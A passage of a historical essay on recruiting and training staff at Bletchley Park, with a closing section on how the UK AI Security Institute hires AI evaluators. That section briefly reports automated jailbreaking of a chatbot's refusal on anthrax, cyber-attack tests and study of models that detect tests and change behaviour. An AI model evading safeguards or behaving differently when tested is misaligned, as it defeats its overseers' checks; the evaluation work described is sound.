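| Wrens | 159 | 613 | 1,874 | 2,546 |
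| WAAFs | 162 | 400 | not given | 1,553 |
| All staff | 1,584 | 3,116 | 6,864 | over 10,000 |

In March 1942 one in ten staff members was a Wren. By December 1943 the share was more than one in four, and it stayed at about a quarter in 1944 because other groups were growing too. Wrens and WAAFs together made up nearly half of the School's growth between March 1942 and the end of 1944.

About 400 of the School's staff belonged to the Auxiliary Territorial Service, the women's branch of the army, bringing the total from the three women's services to about 4,500. If three-quarters of the 8,955 people at Bletchley Park in January 1945 were women, about 2,200 of the women were civilians, or two-thirds of the 3,356 civilian staff. These are rough estimates, because the counts come from different weeks and may not cover the same sites.

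The Admiralty, the War Office and the Air Ministry had good reason to lend so many people, since they were the main users of the School's intelligence. The navy sent Wrens to run the codebreaking machines, and the air force sent WAAFs, many of whom operated the communications equipment.

### The demand from the bombes

The bombes needed more operators than any other machine. Smith's estimate of more than 2,000 operators assumed ten for each bombe, but the School's own figure of ten, from July 1942, included mechanics. According to Smith, the bombe section had 1,676 operators, mainly Wrens, and 256 air force mechanics at the end of the war. That is about eight operators and one mechanic for each of the 211 bombes in 1945. The operators worked in three shifts, so on average fewer than three were on duty at each bombe.

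The operators' pay was a small part of the cost of a bombe. One operator, Jean Valentine, started on 15 shillings a week, or £39 a year. At that rate, the eight women on a bombe would have earned £312 a year, while the manufacturer quoted £7,500 for a machine in December 1940. Housing the operators was harder than paying them, because they lived where they worked. By late 1944 the School had five major outstations for bombes, three near Bletchley and two further away at Stanmore and Eastcote.

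Demand for staff also rose because the German navy added a fourth wheel to some of its Enigma machines in February 1942, multiplying the number of settings by 26. Finding one day's settings on the existing bombes could now take as much as 150 days of machine time, or almost two weeks if all twelve of the School's bombes worked on nothing else. In March 1942 planners proposed a new site for up to 49 improved machines and as many as 640 staff, four times the number of Wrens at the School.

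The United States also built bombes, and by 1945 more than 100 American machines were working on the School's problems. At nine people per machine, Britain would otherwise have had to recruit roughly 900 more people.

### How the navy and the School chose Wrens

Women volunteered for the Wrens without knowing that Bletchley existed. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, interviewed former operators and found that many had joined for the uniform, or had hoped to drive cars or crew boats by the sea. They were shocked to find that Bletchley was miles from the coast.

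At the start of the war the Wrens had two branches, one for office workers, drivers and cooks, and the other for stewards, storekeepers and messengers. Nobody had planned for women to operate codebreaking machines. Later, the navy put some recruits into a category called "Special Duties X" after basic training and sent them to HMS Pembroke V, the naval name for Bletchley Park.

Historians disagree about how select the Wrens already were. *Wrens' Calling* (Justin Smith, 2024) says that volunteers came from a wide range of social backgrounds. But it also cites an interviewee of the historian Penny Summerfield who felt that as a middle-class woman she had to join the Wrens because they were the most socially select of the services. According to *Wrens' Calling*, the historian Roberts agrees that the Wrens were far more selective than the army's equivalent, but insists that they chose women for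 their skills and not for their families.

The evidence from Bletchley partly supports both historians. BCS found that almost all the operators it interviewed were middle class, and that many had stayed at school past the usual leaving age or passed entrance exams to their schools. Women like these had both better schooling and better connections, so it is hard to tell which helped them more.

The clearest account of how one section chose its Wrens is *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), a history of the Newmanry's work that its members wrote after the war. The section interviewed Wrens already in the special duties category. It set no fixed requirements, but interviewers normally expected a pass in mathematics in the School Certificate, an exam that pupils took at about 16, or "apparently" good social recommendations. The word "apparently" suggests that the writers were unsure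 how the interviewers had decided.

Of the Wrens who joined, 96 per cent were between 17½ and 20. Nine per cent had been to university, none to study mathematics, and only 28 per cent had held a paid job. They spent up to a fortnight learning the teleprinter alphabet and how the Tunny machine worked, then sat a written test. Because the test covered what they would need at work, it was closer to a work-sample test than a crossword was. The section had already accepted the women and used the test to assign them jobs.

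Selection for the bombes was apparently much less careful. Norah Boswell, who operated one at Stanmore from 1943, remembered that nobody had asked her about puzzles or languages, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. She was tall for her age and often wondered whether the navy had picked her because she could reach the top row of drums, which is plausible because the machine was over six feet high. Bombe operators had hardly any training and learned on the job, according to BCS.

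### Civilian women and the Foreign Office interview

Before the war, the School had planned to hire women as civilians. Denniston got the Treasury's permission for 30 "girls" with a graduate's knowledge of at least two languages, at £3 a week. This came to about £156 a year, roughly a quarter of what the School offered the dons.

Later recruits usually came through an interview at the Foreign Office, which was also the School's cover. Hilary Law, who worked on naval Enigma from 1943, remembered that an official thought she should go for one. Within a month she was at Bletchley listening to a lecture on secrecy, according to Google Arts & Culture.

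Recruiters still relied on personal recommendations, as they had for Welchman's pupils at Cambridge, but they now asked more universities for them. Helene Taylor took a degree at Aberdeen and was well known there for acting and serving on committees. In a memoir under her married name, Aldwinckle, she recalled that the university's principal, William Hamilton Fyfe, recommended her and several other women graduates for interview. She had never been further south than the north of England, and she joined Hut 6 in 1942.

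### Tests for engineers and wireless operators

Technical staff were more likely to face a test, such as H. L. Swatton's practical test or Ken McConnell's exam. A Cable and Wireless engineer recruited four air force wireless operators to introduce high-speed Morse at Bletchley. One of them, Biggart, recalled that they went through "tests and interrogations" after Christmas 1941.

The Post Office supplied the engineers who maintained the Newmanry's machines. In 1942 it asked its regional chief engineers to recommend good men, then chose eight based on their certificates, mostly from City and Guilds, the main body for trade qualifications. It chose later recruits by their qualifications, the work they had done and, where possible, their results at its training centre. Most were telephone workmen aged 20 to 22. They helped build the equipment before maintaining it, and the Post Office observed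 what each man was good at before assigning him a job.

The number of engineers maintaining Tunny eventually reached 45. By early 1944 the armed forces had taken so many Post Office staff that no suitable men were left, and those already on the job worked over 70 hours a week for many months.

Government pay made the shortage worse. In January 1943 the Post Office's research branch could not hire more skilled workmen for its workshop because they could earn more elsewhere, according to BT's *Research Branch Secret War Diary*. The branch considered expanding a private firm's factory at Colnbrook instead. The firm could employ the men at attractive wages while the branch kept control of the work.

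Recruiters could test engineers fairly easily because telephone and wireless work already had recognised skills and certificates. Codebreaking had no equivalent, though the School had once tried to write a test. When Josh Cooper joined in the 1920s, he sat an entrance paper set by his colleague Oliver Strachey. It asked candidates to fill in the missing words of a damaged newspaper article and solve simple arithmetic problems. Cooper wasted time looking for a catch. He did not think the School ever used the exam again, and he described its selection of staff as fairly haphazard right up to the war.

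### Factory methods and college habits

The School's senior managers concluded that the new staff's machine work, particularly on the communications equipment, was so dull that it was "necessary to intervene and institute factory methods". Smith contrasts this with the treatment of translators and cryptanalysts, who were largely free to approach their work as scholars. John Cairncross, the Soviet spy in Hut 3, recalled "an adolescent jocularity" there that reminded him of college.

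The historian Jon Agar has argued that the School changed from a college into an industrial bureaucracy. Smith also discusses the organisation theorist Christopher Grey, who thinks that the two styles coexisted and that managers gave more freedom to staff whose work they considered highly skilled. The Newmanry fits Grey's description better, because it used both styles in one section.

The Newmanry grew from 5 cryptanalysts and 16 Wrens in September 1943 to 22 cryptanalysts and 273 Wrens in April 1945, when a normal shift had 7 cryptanalysts and 67 Wrens. The cryptanalysts changed jobs every week and took turns at research. They discussed new methods at a weekly "Tea Party", which Michie and Good call a democratic assembly. The Wrens worked fixed shifts in fixed jobs so that they would become good at those jobs. All the operators kept log books, which managers used to measure the success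 of each part of the section. Michie and Good thought this made operators more aware of their own efficiency.

The weekly changes caused some confusion, so the section eventually kept its duty officers and the men in charge of finding wheel patterns in place for three weeks at a time. Wrens who had done only one part of the process found it harder and harder to understand the whole.

Newman doubted that the Wrens would like the intellectual effort, but one of his mathematicians, Gordon Preston, persuaded him to allow talks explaining the mathematics, and the talks were popular. In January 1945, four months before the war in Europe ended, four men and fourteen Wrens formed an education committee, which ran voluntary seminars for Colossus operators outside working hours.

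The section divided its staff by sex as well as by skill. Michie and Good write that the Wrens, "unlike men", had fixed shifts and jobs, and they refer to the 29 incoming cryptanalysts as men. But they report that several Wrens showed ability in cryptanalysis, and that engineers trained others to test the machines. Some of these women could probably have done more if the section had moved them between jobs as it did the men.

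Staff outside the machine rooms were also dissatisfied. The National Archives describes a letter in which Welchman apologised to de Grey for an outburst earlier that day and explained that Hut 6's problems were mainly about the morale of its women.

### Women who worked as cryptanalysts

Popular accounts often call everyone at Bletchley a codebreaker, which makes it hard to tell how many women were cryptanalysts. Jane Hughes, for example, was a decoder in Hut 6. On 25 May 1941 she decoded a message that revealed where the German battleship Bismarck was heading, and the navy sank the ship two days later. Her work was as necessary as the cryptanalysts', but it consisted of setting up a British cipher machine with a key that others had already found, typing in the message and checking whether German came out.

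Women had worked as cryptanalysts in Britain since the First World War, and at least fifteen did codebreaking above an elementary level between the wars. The most senior, Emily Anderson, was one of the School's fourteen senior assistants in 1939. Wendy White and Phoebe Senyard were on similar grades in 1922. White became a cryptanalyst for the rest of her career, and by 1945 Senyard was running the secretariat of a naval section.

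Only two of the 72 people on Denniston's emergency list of September 1939 were women, Miss A. M. Dale and Miss F. Ede. The School listed eighteen more women separately, as clerical staff. Other women got a chance during the war. Marie Rose Egan, a junior assistant in 1939, worked as a cryptanalyst in London and later in Egypt, and Joan Wingfield worked on Italian naval codes.

Mavis Lever, who married Keith Batey in 1942, was the best known. She worked for Dilly Knox, whose section consisted largely of women, and her work on Italian naval messages contributed to the British victory at Matapan in March 1941. Admiral Godfrey, the director of naval intelligence, sent word that the victory was "entirely due to" Knox "and his girls". Lever was the daughter of a postal worker and a seamstress, and was studying German when war broke out at University College London, part of the university whose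 candidates Denniston had found unsatisfactory in 1938.

Staff grades are the best guide to how many women did similar work, but they are not reliable. Senior civilians usually had the grade of temporary senior assistant officer, and the next grade down was temporary junior assistant officer. A woman with one of these grades in a codebreaking section may well have been a cryptanalyst, but the Bletchley Roll of Honour does not record when she reached the grade, or in which section. Some senior assistants were managers. Rhoda Welsford, for example, may have received the grade for running a group that studied wireless call signs.

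Counting staff by grade can also miss cryptanalysts. Joan Clarke's official grade was linguist, so anyone relying on the staff lists would take her for a translator. Few women have been confirmed as cryptanalysts so far, and nobody can say how many more were listed under other grades.

### Recruiting women codebreakers in the United States

The United States recruited women for codebreaking on a similar scale. Most of what follows comes from Liza Mundy's book *Code Girls* and from reviews and summaries of it. The army and navy ran separate codebreaking offices, and they looked for women in different places.

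The navy began much as Denniston had. In autumn 1941, selected students at the Seven Sisters, a group of elite women's colleges, received letters inviting them to meet senior professors. At Wellesley, the professors asked whether the students liked crosswords and whether they planned to marry soon. Those who liked crosswords and had no plans to marry soon could sign a confidentiality agreement and join the project, according to New America's *The Women Who Helped America Crack Axis Codes* (2017). The colleges' presidents had met that year to discuss the request, and selected students took private courses to find out whether they had a talent for the work, according to Vassar's *Cracking the Codes*.

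The US Army recruited more widely than the US Navy. It sent officers to state colleges and, from 1943, looked for schoolteachers, according to HistoryNet's *America counted on bright young women to break Axis codes*. The navy wanted women who were clever and well connected, and made most of its college recruits officers. The army mostly left its women as civilians but was willing to put them in charge, so male officers often reported to civilian women.

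By 1945 Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking centre, had 10,500 staff, of whom 7,000 were women, according to the CIA's review of Mundy's *Code Girls*. That is two-thirds, a little below the proportion at Bletchley. The US National Archives says that the army and navy recruited more than 10,000 women, most of them former teachers. Fewer than 5 per cent of American women had a college education at the time, and teaching was one of the few jobs open to those who did. The army could therefore find thousands of educated women in one profession, many of them in small towns that professors at elite colleges would not have thought of.

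The question about weddings and the navy's preference for particular colleges were both barriers to women entering codebreaking, although the CIA's reviewer writes that there were none at the time.

The army's experience is good evidence that a large codebreaking office did not have to recruit through a small social circle. It is weaker evidence about who could make the first break into a new cipher, because the totals include women who did other jobs, such as sorting messages and keeping records of ships and troop movements, which Vassar also describes. The army and navy attacked different ciphers, so comparing their results would not show whether teachers or Seven Sisters graduates made better cryptanalysts.

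## Training codebreakers and translators from scratch

After Japan attacked Malaya and Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the School needed people who could read Japanese, and Britain had very few. The School of Oriental and African Studies in London (SOAS) was the only British university institution that taught the language. It had produced two graduates in Japanese in its first 23 years, according to *Books* (Clements, 2022), a review of *Eavesdropping on the Emperor* by Peter Kornicki, the main historian of the wartime courses. The US Army could recruit from Japanese American families, but Britain had no such pool.

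Well before the war with Japan, SOAS tried and failed to persuade the government to start training linguists immediately (Kornicki, 2018, *Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS*). A Colonel Grimsdale had also pressed for a reserve of linguists, though he had noticed that some men who attempted such languages "either take to drink or go a bit potty".

### Why the codebreakers needed Japanese

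The Japanese navy's main code, which the Allies called JN-25, had two layers. A clerk replaced each word or phrase with a five-figure group from a codebook. He then added another five-figure group from a second book, without carrying. If the code group was 41235 and the added group was 28417, he sent 69642.

In 1939 John Tiltman, who ran the School's military section, worked out how to strip off the added figures. Codebreakers still had to work out what each remaining code group, such as 41235, meant by comparing the messages in which it appeared and thinking of a Japanese word that would fit all of them. By late 1941 British and American codebreakers had recovered less than a tenth of the codebook's 50,000 entries, according to the NSA's *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007). This work started over whenever the Japanese issued a new codebook.

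### Three years or six months

Language experts told Tiltman that training a Japanese linguist would take at least three years. MK Heritage's *Japanese Code School* puts SOAS's estimate at five years and says that SOAS agreed under pressure to a two-year course. Clements mentions estimates of up to seven years.

These figures probably describe different levels of skill. The five years were for full training. Three years was also the longest the armed services had given the few officers they sent to Japan to learn the language, so it may just have been the usual figure. The experts had in mind people who could hold a conversation and understand fine shades of meaning. Tiltman only needed people who could read military messages, which had a small, repetitive vocabulary, and he thought six months would be enough.

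Tiltman had some experience to go on. In 1933 he had solved a system that Japanese military attachés had used since 1927, learning the rudiments of the language as he went. Two retired consuls-general who knew Japanese well had already failed to solve it and found his success hard to accept. But Tiltman was one of the best cryptanalysts in the country, so his progress was a poor guide to what a class could do. His limited knowledge also slowed him down. In 1935 he spent weeks reconstructing what he thought was a Japanese military code, until a friend who knew Chinese told him it was the public code for sending Chinese characters by telegraph.

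### Tuck and his first class

Tiltman chose Oswald Tuck, a 65-year-old retired naval officer, to teach the class. Tuck had left school at 15 to do calculations at the Royal Observatory, and had started learning Japanese on his own while teaching navigation on a warship in East Asia. He had no degree, so Denniston's searches of Oxford and Cambridge would not have found him. Since 1939 he had been censoring the dispatches of Japanese journalists in London. That work ended when the government interned the journalists in December 1941, and his department offered him to the Admiralty. Tiltman interviewed him on 22 December, and the first class met six weeks later.

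MK Heritage must be wrong that Tuck had taught Japanese for over 40 years. He first visited Japan in November 1900, and after he came home in 1909 he worked mostly as a translator and naval historian.

Tiltman was advised to look for students with classics scholarships. He approached Alexander Lindsay, the master of Balliol College, Oxford, and Martin Charlesworth, the president of St John's College, Cambridge. The School already favoured classicists, and they were still available because nobody had yet thought of a use for them, whereas most students of science and modern languages had gone to other war work. Clements reports that interviewers for the language courses asked candidates about chess, their taste in music and how long they took to do the Times crossword.

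Hugh Lloyd-Jones, later professor of Greek at Oxford, was among those Lindsay recommended after they had done well in their examinations. Wilson (2018), in *Lloyd-Jones, Peter Hugh Jefferd, 1922-2009*, adds that some others, "less carefully selected", came from Cambridge. Lloyd-Jones was from Oxford, so this description may only reflect rivalry between the universities.

The class of 22 men and one woman met on 2 February 1942 in a room above a gas showroom in Bedford. Tuck owned the few dictionaries and textbooks they had. He devised the course himself and left out conversation so the students could concentrate on the formal military Japanese they would meet in messages.

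This was still hard. Japanese has no articles, often leaves out the subject of a sentence and puts the verb at the end. According to the CIA's review of *Eavesdropping on the Emperor*, decoded messages also reached the translator as unbroken blocks of Roman letters, so he first had to decide where each word began and ended. Many Japanese words sound alike and look the same in Roman letters, even though their written characters differ. In a naval message, *kōkai* could mean a voyage, the high seas or the Yellow Sea.

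The course finished on 27 June, in slightly less than the six months Tiltman had allowed. Tuck wrote that the results were beyond all expectations, and the School decided to run it again. Eleven courses trained more than 220 students, nine of them women. The dates of three courses show that they became longer.

| Course | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 February to 27 June 1942 | 21 weeks |
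| Fifth | 31 August 1943 to 18 February 1944 | 24 weeks |
| Eleventh | 5 May to 10 November 1945 | 27 weeks |

Tuck may have found five months too short, though the last course continued after Japan's surrender, when there was no longer any hurry.

Later students came by more varied routes. One recruit, in a memoir on Bletchley Park's website, remembered a letter telling him that he had been chosen but not what for. He joined the army in January 1943 and did six weeks of basic training before he reached Bedford, where about twenty privates studied Japanese every day. The School also used the course to retrain its own staff. Elizabeth Anderson, who had worked at Bletchley since 1939, learned Japanese there and went to Mauritius as a translator and teacher, according to the Embassy of Japan in the UK's *How did Elizabeth Anderson learn Japanese in 1943?*

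### What the graduates did

The first class went to the naval, military and air sections at Bletchley and to Denniston's diplomatic section in Berkeley Street, London. Some of them later worked at listening stations in Colombo, Delhi and Mauritius as translators, cryptanalysts or both. Students from the wartime courses also read the despatches of Oshima Hiroshi, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. The Embassy of Japan in the UK calls these despatches invaluable in the struggle against Nazi Germany.

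Critics complained that Bedford graduates could not speak Japanese and would miss the language's subtleties because they were not scholars of the Far East. Tiltman generally did not reply, since he had never meant to teach them spoken Japanese or those subtleties. In December 1945 Frank Birch, by then a deputy director of the School, wrote to Tuck praising his "tremendous triumph over wrongheaded experts, red tape, neglect". Birch knew the School's work on Japan well, but he was thanking a 69-year-old teacher and was unlikely to include criticism.

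The linguists' best-known successes are not clear evidence that the course worked either. In April 1942 most of the British Eastern Fleet escaped a Japanese attack at Ceylon because linguists had translated a warning in time. Those linguists had learned Japanese elsewhere, since Tuck's first class was still studying in Bedford. The CIA's reviewer describes later successes in Burma and the Philippines without saying where the translators had trained.

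Gandy reports that Hugh Denham, a classics student whom the School had recruited from Cambridge, thought Bletchley's work on Japanese naval messages was almost worthless. The important listening stations for Japanese messages were in East Africa, India and the Far East, thousands of miles from Bletchley, and people there could decode the simpler messages on the spot. If Denham was right, the School trained its naval translators well but kept too many of them in the wrong place.

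SOAS needed native speakers as teachers because its students had to learn to speak the language. Its teachers included Otome Daniels, the Japanese wife of the teacher Frank Daniels, and some Japanese whom the government had released from internment. One of them, Matsukawa Baiken, had been a London correspondent for a Japanese news agency, so Tuck may well have censored his dispatches.

### The cryptanalysis course

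Tiltman also set up a course for new cryptanalysts, because he remembered starting in 1920, when someone showed him a cipher and told him to break it. Ernst Fetterlein, formerly the chief cryptanalyst of tsarist Russia, then gave him hints on recognising and attacking types of cipher, but didn't take the trouble to train anyone else in the office. Tiltman thought this approach might suit a few people in peacetime but would be a disaster with a large wartime intake.

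The school that gave the course began at an air force depot in Buckingham and then moved to Bedford, according to the online encyclopedia article *Bletchley Park*. Stanley Sedgewick, the Telegraph crossword contestant, learned the fundamentals there. Some of Tuck's students took a short course in cryptography after their Japanese. Lloyd-Jones had a few weeks' further training after four months of Japanese, probably on the same kind of course. One of Tuck's students recalled that Tiltman and Josh Cooper, who ran the Air Section, sometimes came over from Bletchley during the language course.

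Many recruits had no such preparation. Bletchley Park's *Learning the Ropes* (2024), a podcast with its historian David Kenyon, describes recruits learning on the job and in courses, some better organised than others. In the Testery, which worked on Tunny, the more experienced men worked in one room as "breakers", with the others next to them as "setters". According to an account reproduced by Codes and Ciphers, Newman's section got most of its important ideas from men doing routine jobs, who wrote them down in research logs and developed them later.

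### Using a course to choose people

Tiltman believed that cryptanalysts were born with their talent and that training could only stimulate the intelligence and imagination they already had. If he was right, a course was useful partly because it showed who had the talent. Breaking practice ciphers also served as a work-sample test, one much longer than a twelve-minute crossword test.

Donald Michie came to the cipher class straight from school and had no university record. His work in the class was probably the main evidence that he could be a cryptanalyst.

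In the invented crossword contest, the puzzle and an interview left between 3 and 4 good candidates and about 10 unsuitable ones. Suppose they all take a course, and the teachers pass nine in ten of the good candidates and only one in ten of the others. About three good people and one unsuitable one would pass, so about three-quarters of those who pass would be suitable, compared with 27 per cent before the course. But the School would have to feed, house and teach some 10 people it will not use as cryptanalysts.

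It could often use them for something else, so a wrong choice did less harm. But some students failed altogether. The School tried an eleven-week course in spoken Japanese for people who would listen to radio conversations, and its instructor said that after the fifth week "they're either carried away screaming or they're nipponified". He was joking and gave no numbers. At one of the US Navy's language schools, apparently, any student who scored below 80 per cent in a week had to leave.

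### Why short courses were enough

Training material had been scarce before the war. When Tiltman set up the military section in 1930, the army lent him three officers to train for three or four years each, but there were so few military messages that he used whatever other sections had no time for, which annoyed the War Office. By 1942 the School had more real messages than it could read, so its trainees could practise on the kind they would later work on.

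Good teachers were harder to find. Tuck had been unemployed, so hiring him took nobody away from other war work. From the second course on, though, he needed help and had his best students teach, particularly Eric Ceadel, and each student who stayed to teach meant one fewer translator. SOAS did the same with Douglas Mills, who began the translators' course in January 1943 and was teaching by the end of the year.

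Tiltman's experience with Hong Kong suggests that the training was worthwhile. In 1937 he tried to pass his work on Japanese army ciphers to the British codebreaking office there, but its inexperienced staff could not keep up with the changes the Japanese made every six to nine months. He succeeded in 1939, after sending out a couple of cryptanalysts he had trained. The existing staff had also had two more years to learn, so the new arrivals may not have been the only reason the transfer worked.

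The students were also unusually able. More than forty of the scholars on the British Academy's list appear in Kornicki's 2019 book about Bedford, which includes a biography of every student. Some of the forty may not have studied there, but if most did, nearly a fifth of Tuck's students became academics. Several became professors of Chinese or Japanese, and Ceadel was Cambridge's first lecturer in Japanese. Students this able might have learned to read military Japanese in six months from almost any competent teacher.

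Nobody can tell how much was due to Tuck, because no one gave his course to a group of people chosen at random, or gave similar classicists a different course. The later classes are little help, because their students may not have been ordinary recruits either. One sailor, taken off a warship on the Clyde, remembered his class as mostly seamen, but he had been an undergraduate at Peterhouse, Cambridge, and so had another student he met at Bedford. A third student became a professor of English at Yale.

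## How governments have hired AI evaluators, 2023 to 2026

Tiltman could turn classicists into translators in six months because Oswald Tuck already knew Japanese and could teach it. When the British government decided in 2023 to test advanced AI systems itself, hardly anyone had done that work, and many of those with experience worked for the companies whose systems it wanted to test. Bevin's officials could order people into war work, but the government of 2023 had to persuade people to join, usually for far less money than they could earn elsewhere.

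### What AI evaluators do

An AI evaluator tests an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters a company uses to make its system refuse dangerous requests. Britain's evaluators work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

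Some evaluators attack safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts do this for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax, and it refused to answer. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the group, said they pass their results to the company behind the chatbot, which tries to fix the problem. His team had recently broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

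Other evaluators measure what a system can do. The cyber team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for AI models to attack, according to the job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026. The team also sets hacking exercises and tests new models before their release. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

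When a model fails a test like this, the evaluator has to decide whether the model lacks the skill or whether they gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. AISI also studies whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make a reassuring result unreliable.

Chance can also mislead an evaluator. A model that succeeds on 14 per cent of its attempts will still fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. So an evaluator who sees a model fail a task 20 times out of 20 can't rule out a success rate of about one in seven, which would be alarming if the task were a real attack that someone could easily repeat.

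An evaluator must be able to run large AI models and design experiments, and must know something about the subject of the test, such as hacking or biology. Few people can do all of this, and AI companies want to hire them too. Geoffrey Irving, who led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that all safety work was short of staff, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, "especially among the smaller set of senior researchers". He was trying to persuade such people to join him, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

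### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street in 2023. He recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That year the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and in November Sunak announced a permanent institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

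Hogarth's organisation took its first senior researchers from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became a research director. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started in April 2024. Before he accepted, he asked what he would work on, since other people were already doing the evaluations. When someone asked what he thought, he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. At first he worked mainly on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use, but he gradually moved to advising most of the institute's research teams.

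The institute advertised jobs as well as approaching well-known researchers. In January 2024 it sought research engineers, research scientists and evaluation team leaders through Civil Service Jobs, the government's general recruitment site, as Wired-Gov recorded. It later opened its own job board, which uses the same kind of commercial software as technology companies. The board probably reached people the earlier adverts had missed, since someone looking for a job in AI might not think to search a government site.

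Published figures for AISI's size differ because they count different people. The AI Security Institute's *About* gives more than 100 technical staff. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a March 2026 job advert that still uses the old name, AI Safety Institute, gives around 250 staff in all. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, probably counting only technical staff. The other staff include policy specialists, administrators and civil servants from other departments.

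### Exceptions to fair and open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to be selected "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". In practice, a department advertises a post, anyone eligible can apply, and the best candidate gets it. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator, make exceptions. According to the Commission's *Exceptions*, these must meet the needs of the civil service or help it take part in a government employment scheme.

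A review by the Civil Service Commission (2024) explains that departments can make many temporary appointments of up to two years themselves but need the Commission's approval for others. Exceptions are not rare. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission 'satisfied' with how departments are using exceptions* (2024) reports 6,977 for 2023–24.

They became controversial in the summer of 2024, after the new Labour government gave civil service posts to people with links to the party. On 30 August the head of the Commission wrote to every department to restate the law (Stuart, 2024). After a review in November, the Commission said it was "largely satisfied" with how departments were making these appointments.

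AISI's hiring came under the same scrutiny. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT said it had made 14 appointments by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024 (*Appointments by exception between 19 August and 4 July 2024*). In reply to another, it explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff at AISI with skills that the civil service lacked (*Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*). Scarce skills are a much better reason for an exception than a party connection, but an outsider would find it hard to check how scarce each recruit's skills were.

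AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help that year. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute argued that it had to set up its team urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the specialist skills it needed. The candidates it wanted were also used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission gives no source for that figure, which seems short even for a technology company.

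The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". Instead of considering appointments one at a time, it approved a group of them in advance, on conditions:

1. The job had to be of an agreed type.
2. AISI had to assess candidates in an agreed way, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. AISI had to report regularly on the people it appointed.

The pilot began with a small number of posts. The Commission allowed more once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations. A Civil Service Commission list (2025) includes AISI's head of testing, appointed for 24 months in April 2025, and its head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend).

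Under a class approval, AISI did not have to hold an open competition but still had to test its candidates, whereas Welchman had hired his own pupils with hardly any formal interview. The Commission and Leung both describe the pilot as a success, but they ran it together and give no figures for how much faster AISI hired or how well the recruits did.

Outsiders can't work this out from the Commission's list either. It covers only senior posts, so most of AISI's evaluators don't appear on it. It also leaves out people whose names are confidential and counts every secondment (a loan of staff from another employer) as an exception, even if the person won an open competition.

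### Pay

AISI cannot pay specialists enough on ordinary civil service grades, so it adds a technical allowance to a normal base salary. The August 2026 advert gives these bands.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
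| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At Level 7 the allowance makes up almost half of total pay. The government also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, but only on base salary. Someone at Level 7 therefore gets a contribution of about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the full £145,000.

These salaries are high for the civil service. The official in charge of AISI's talent and operations, who would manage its recruitment, could expect between £81,000 and £117,800, less than AISI's best-paid evaluators. DSIT offered £174,000 for the director general who oversees AISI and about 500 staff, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The non-technical post described in AISI's *Strategy Lead* paid £54,415, and AISI assessed candidates on standard civil service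 behaviours such as "Seeing the Big Picture".

AISI's salaries are low compared with what AI companies offer. The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, while all but its senior leaders earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. The Times did not name the staff or give their offers, and such packages often include shares whose value can rise or fall. Even so, AISI could not afford to compete. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would cost about £74 million a year, more than its annual budget of £66 million.

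AISI can also attract people by offering access to unreleased models and a direct connection to ministers. Some staff described their time there as a government "tour of duty". Irving had been uneasy at AI companies because safety research there also speeds up AI development. When he asked people whether he should move, all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

People willing to give up most of what they could earn elsewhere to test AI for the government are likely to think AI's dangers are serious. That may make them determined testers, but it also means AISI probably has few staff who are sceptical about the risks.

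### Obstacles that staff describe

Peter Wallich, who worked at AISI as a senior adviser on AI risk, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. He also said that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent.

Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' names from the people reading their applications. For most jobs this guards against the favouritism that brought many men from King's College, Cambridge, to Bletchley. But a specialist in AI testing may be best known for a particular paper or piece of software, and hiding the name can hide that too. Standardised panels are fair because they ask every candidate the same questions, but an interviewer who does not know the field may not recognise an excellent answer.

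The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to get round this with its own tests. According to its *Careers* page, candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews. A coding test is a work-sample test, so an assessor learns more about a candidate from it than from a standard question. The institute does not require the rigid answer formats that candidates for other civil service jobs learn to use.

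The process takes time. Candidates for the programme manager's job in the cyber team went through six stages:

1. A CV and a cover note of up to 500 words.
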